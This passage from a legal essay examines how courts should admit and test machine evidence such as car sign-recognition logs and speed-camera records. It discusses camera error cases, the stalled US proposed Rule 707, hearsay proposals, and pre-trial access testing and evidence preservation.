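Sign recognition in cars would fit the German doctrine badly. Radar and laser devices measure a physical quantity under fixed conditions, and a court can subtract a few km/h to allow for error. No such deduction works when software mistakes a 50 for an 80. An update may also change the software. The doctrine's presumption is hardest to justify when somebody has deliberately altered the sign. Sign logs are therefore closer to the exceptional cases in which a German court has to examine the measurement.

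Even established camera systems make serious mistakes. In 2012 the Baltimore Sun reported on a driver ticketed for doing 38 mph in a 25 mph zone. The ticket's own photographs and video showed the car standing at a red light with its brake lights on. An audit of the city's cameras later put their error rate at over 10%, though officials had claimed it was less than 0.25%. The driver could prove the mistake because the system had kept the pictures. If it had recorded only the speed, the driver would have had no evidence from the camera to dispute it.

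A camera can also measure the speed correctly but compare it with the wrong limit. In December 2025 National Highways, which runs England's motorways, disclosed about 2,650 cases since 2021 in which a delay between cameras and variable speed signs, rather than tampering, had led the system to flag drivers wrongly.

### The American proposal for machine evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a human expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But a party can sometimes offer a machine's output through a technician who ran the machine without knowing how it works. The party then mainly has to authenticate the output, which Rule 901(b)(9) allows with evidence that a process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording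 confuses authenticity with reliability, and the concern that abolishing the rule would cause trouble for simple machine evidence.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. The rule would have applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments (UIC Law Library, *Proposed New FRE 707*). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

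The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the proposal because it would stop parties from using AI to avoid the checks on human experts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported that aim but thought the text would encourage unreliable evidence. Critics worried that a rule for machine output offered without an expert would encourage parties to leave the expert out. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That is a good answer, since the proposal would have added a test where there may now be none.

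The committee revised the draft in May 2026. Judge Jesse Furman explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence and requires notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

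Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge should consider whether anyone has tested the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. Tests on clean signs would not meet that standard if the car misread a sign with stickers on it. The judge should also consider which records the system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the other party have access. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude it, although proof of a low error rate may justify admitting it.

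But the rule might not apply to a sign label. It covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and a person needs no expertise to testify that a sign showed 50. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its car's label is outside the rule, even though a neural network produced it. The opposing party would answer that explaining the network requires expertise. An analysis of why the car misread the sign would fall under the expert rules much more clearly. If the committee wants to cover cases like this one, it should say whether the rule depends on the difficulty of the question or of the process that answers it.

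Rule 707 has stalled as a draft, so in December 2026 American courts still have to rely on the existing rules. The committee decided in May not to publish the revised draft for comment and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then over three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the symposium planned for October was to consider whether the rule was necessary at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by late 2026 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

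Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. A witness could then no longer simply repeat a chatbot's conclusion, but exceptions to the hearsay rule would still let in some AI evidence. Roth had rejected a broad rule of this kind in 2017, partly because the hearsay rule depends on the oath and cross-examination. Bellin's change might also do little to keep out car logs, because American law already has a hearsay exception for records that a business keeps routinely. A manufacturer's logs could well qualify unless the other side showed that they were untrustworthy.

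### Letting the record in, with checks

A court that refused car logs altogether would often be left with worse evidence. A driver facing a claim has a reason to remember the sign as "80", and a bystander may not have looked at it. The log was made at the time, by software with no motive to favour either side. Roth accepts that the shift from human to machine evidence has, on the whole, made fact-finding more accurate. Excluding the logs would also disadvantage injured people, because a log may be their only proof that the software failed.

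The disagreement is mainly about how much checking a log needs before a court admits it. Some commenters on Rule 707 wanted an expert every time, others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, and a few saw no problem yet that needed a rule. Requiring an expert for every log would be expensive, especially for a cyclist or a defendant with little money. Validation tests are cheaper once they exist, but the manufacturer usually runs them and may never have included altered signs.

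Roth puts more weight on access before the trial. The other side could test the machine with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert, and could see its earlier outputs, as lawyers see a witness's earlier statements. Welton (2024) argues that confronting a machine in this way is practical and that the right method depends on the type of machine. Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn make a related proposal to build evidence law around processes as well as witnesses (Vanderbilt University, *How to cross-examine a machine in court*, 2019). For sign recognition, such access seems more valuable than an expert's general assurance, because the dispute is about one picture, which the software can process again.

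Manufacturers will object that access exposes trade secrets and could help attackers design better stickers. A court could reduce both risks by letting a neutral expert run the tests under a confidentiality order. The expert would only need to report the results for this sign and wouldn't have to publish the model. A judge could also tell the jury not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, as the draft note to Rule 707 suggests. This instruction is easy to give, but it can't help jurors identify a particular error.

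The picture also needs checking, since someone could use an image generator to add or remove stickers. Under another draft, Rule 901(c), a party alleging such a fabrication would first have to present evidence of it. The party offering the picture would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The sign itself, the original files with intact timestamps, and a record of who handled the files would help to answer such a challenge.

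In the first days after a crash, police should photograph the sign from the driver's position, including in infrared if they can, and keep the stickers or the whole sign before a road crew cleans it. Lawyers should immediately ask the manufacturer to preserve the car's pictures and software version, because an update or routine deletion may make the test impossible to repeat. If the alteration was a shadow or a projection, it may have left nothing on the sign, and the stored picture may be the only evidence.
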